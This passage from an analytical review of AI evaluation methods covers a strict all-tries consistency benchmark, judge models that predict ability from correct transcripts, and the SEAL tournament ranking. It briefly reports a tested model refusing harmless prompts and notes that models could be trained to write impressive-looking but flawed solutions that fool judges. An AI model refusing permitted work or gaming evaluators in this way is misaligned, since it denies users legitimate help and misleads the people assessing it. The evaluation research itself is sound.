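where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c, and C(6, 4) is 15. A prompt scores 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the scores of a family's four prompts gives the chance that all 16 tries succeed. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right therefore scores only 33% for that family.

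| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

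The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single try but average 85.8% when all 16 tries have to succeed. If tries were independent, a model with a 98% chance on each would succeed four times in a row 92% of the time, and 16 times in a row 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than that because it gets nearly all the prompts right every time and about 2% of them wrong almost every time. Repeating a prompt therefore reveals little about this model that a single try wouldn't. Its score drops to 92.4% when it has to succeed on four different prompts. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, is much less consistent, often getting a prompt right on one try and wrong on the next.

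Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solve at least one prompt in nearly every family. This standard is generous, since a model that always miscounted the objects in three pictures and always got the fourth right would meet it. In their analysis, about half of the average shortfall comes from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, so some of what they call unreliability is inability to solve a particular prompt.

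The stricter score separates models that are nearly tied on single tries. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on one try and by 11.9 points on all 16 tries. The margins of error also grow, but by less. By the simple formula for independent scores, the lead rises from 1.9 to 3.0 standard errors. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over GPT-6.2 Sol is still only 1.6 standard errors.

However, the ranking isn't a ranking of general ability. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index but about 10 points lower here. Roughly 3 of those 10 points come from harmless prompts that Fable 5.2 refused and from answers that reached the length limit.

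Harder questions don't measure a model's reliability on routine work, which may matter more than its best performance to someone deciding whether to let it work unsupervised. Sixteen successes in a row are weak evidence that a model is reliable enough for a critical task, because a model that fails 5% of the time would still achieve them 44% of the time if its tries were independent. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent tries without a failure. Easy questions make that many tries more practical because they are usually cheap to run and check.

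### How the researchers chose the prompts

Although the prompts are easy for people, Kelly and colleagues picked them because models fail them. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they applied the same rule to the variants, using seven models. This is a mild form of adversarial filtering, since a third of the original prompts would pass by chance even if each of the five models had a 98% chance of answering correctly on every try. Still, because of this filter, the scores don't show how often models fail at ordinary requests.

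Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so they couldn't have been used to filter them. Earlier models from the same families were used, though, and that can put their successors at a disadvantage. Of the seven models in the filter, three were Google's, three were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. The filter may therefore have favoured OpenAI's models, which took four of the top six places.

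Selecting questions that models fail also tends to collect faulty ones. Four people tried each original prompt, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three people solved its original. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 families for problems such as ambiguity and wrong answers. Any faults the audit missed matter more under the strict score, because one wrong answer key can reduce a whole family's score to zero. If 1% of the remaining prompts had wrong keys, each in a different family, a model that made no mistakes would score about 96%. Such faults could explain some of the 7.6 points by which GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of 100%.

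People answered 90.8% of the final original prompts correctly, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on the whole test. Kelly and colleagues attribute all of the mistakes to the people, not the prompts. Someone with a 91% chance of answering correctly on each of 16 independent tries would get all 16 right only about a fifth of the time. A model can therefore fall well short of a perfect score and still be more reliable than a person working without tools.

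### Where the models fail

About 73% of the wrong answers come from misreading a picture. The most common mistakes are misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In another 8%, the model answers a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition has changed. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, sorted the errors into these categories, but Gemini 4 Carbon agreed on the category 84% of the time and found almost the same share of visual errors.

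More reasoning helps much less with pictures than with mathematics and step-by-step procedures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its all-16 score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and procedural families, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

People showed the opposite pattern on a larger set of candidate prompts, with the highest accuracy on visual questions (84%) and the lowest on mathematical and procedural ones (76%).

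This test may not stay useful for long either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.2% on all 16 tries, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 86.9%. Google DeepMind is already looking for more prompts through a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that frontier models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

### Comparing correct solutions

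A transcript records a model's work on a question, including its reasoning where available, its tool use and its answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* investigates whether transcripts of correct solutions to easy questions can predict a model's ability on harder ones.

The researchers simulated saturation using existing benchmarks and models. They grouped the models by half-year of release and took the three best from one half-year. They treated the items that all three had solved as saturated and used the rest to measure the ability of the next half-year's models. The prediction methods could use only correct transcripts from the saturated items.

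In the most successful method, a judge model reads two correct transcripts for the same item and decides which came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, because judges may favour whichever transcript comes first. The researchers first have it compare older models whose abilities they know, which shows how strongly its preferences respond to a difference in ability. If the judge then prefers a new model to an old one in a share w of comparisons, the new model's ability is roughly

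θ_new = θ_old + ln( w / (1 − w) ) / k

where k is the judge's sensitivity. If the old model has an ability of 1, k is 2 and the new model wins 75% of the comparisons, its estimated ability is 1.55. The final prediction combines such estimates from several old models and benchmarks.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline without transcripts, which is the study's 5.3-fold reduction. In unsquared terms, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5, or 2.3-fold.

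The baseline was also easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the older ones, in effect assuming no progress. By the study's estimates, the models' average ability in coding rose by about 1.2 between early and late 2025, and by another 1.0 in the following half-year. A forecast that assumed each rise would match the previous one would have been harder to beat.

The method worked best in coding and cybersecurity, the only two subjects where its advantage was statistically significant. It also beat the baseline on six commercial models in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judge had no access to their reasoning. In mathematics and science, where the researchers could test it on models going back to early 2024, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases.

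The method failed worst in early 2025, when reasoning models first appeared in the data. It underestimated the mathematical ability of five of them by 2.1 to 3.0. When an estimate is 2.5 too low, the one-parameter model of item response theory predicts an 8% chance of solving an item that the model actually has a 50% chance of solving. Hiding the reasoning from the judge roughly halved the squared error, but the estimates were still poor. An evaluator who used this method to decide which models need stronger safeguards would have missed a large advance.

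One of the study's examples shows how a judge can pick the stronger model for a poor reason. Two models had correctly answered a GPQA Diamond question about the possible energies of a quantum system. The weaker one mostly recalled a standard result, while the stronger one derived it, and the judge picked the derivation whichever answer came first. But the derivation contained a mistake that the judge missed. It had apparently rewarded the answer for including a proof, without checking the proof. If developers knew that evaluators used such judges, they could train models to write more impressive-looking solutions without making them more capable.

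Transcripts could help evaluators compare similar models while a harder test is being prepared. But the method requires measurements of older models' abilities, which the researchers obtained using harder, unsaturated items. Evaluators would also need new hard items to notice when a new kind of model no longer fits the old pattern.

### Ranking answers in a tournament

In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use a model as a judge, but to rank the answers themselves. They chose four saturated benchmarks and eight models with similar scores on each. For every task, GPT-5.5 sorts the eight answers into rough tiers, which determine the pairings for a knockout tournament. It then judges each match by fixed principles, such as correctness and clarity, and a checklist of more specific questions. After a close match, it adds a question to the checklist about what separated the two answers,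 for use in later rounds. The final ranking combines the results from all tasks.

In one programming task, the code has to check that its inputs are integers. The original checklist had only a broad question about whether the code handled details that the official tests don't cover. SEAL added more precise questions, including whether the code rejects 3.0, which is a whole number but isn't stored as an integer. Such questions can expose flaws in code that passes the tests.

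Comparing every pair of the eight answers takes 28 calls to the judge per task, while SEAL takes about 12, which reduced the estimated cost on HumanEval from $174 to $59. The table shows how well three rankings correlate with the ranking from comparing every pair, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Benchmark | Original scores | Tournament with a fixed checklist | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
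| HumanEval (programming) | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.57 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| BFCL-v2 (using software tools) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

With only eight models, two adjacent models trading places in the ranking can account for the difference between 0.93 and 0.95. The new checklist questions made a clearer difference on GSM8K and BFCL-v2. SEAL also ranked the same model first as the full comparison did on all four benchmarks.

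However, GPT-5.5 also judged the full comparison, using the same principles. The high correlations therefore show that SEAL is a more efficient way to find out which answers GPT-5.5 judges better, but not that the higher-ranked models are more capable. On GSM8K, its judgments partly reversed the ranking by correct answers. That ranking may have been mostly luck because the scores were so close, but GPT-5.5 may also have rewarded clear writing. For MMLU, the principles include helpfulness and style, so a model can move up without answering more questions correctly.

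SEAL could be useful for choosing among models that all answer correctly, if the quality of the explanation or code matters. Its rankings are also stable. Four complete runs on HumanEval had an average correlation of 0.97 and always produced the same winner. But a judge that consistently favored a certain style would also give stable rankings. Evaluators would have to compare SEAL's rankings with the same models' results on harder problems to find out whether it measures ability.
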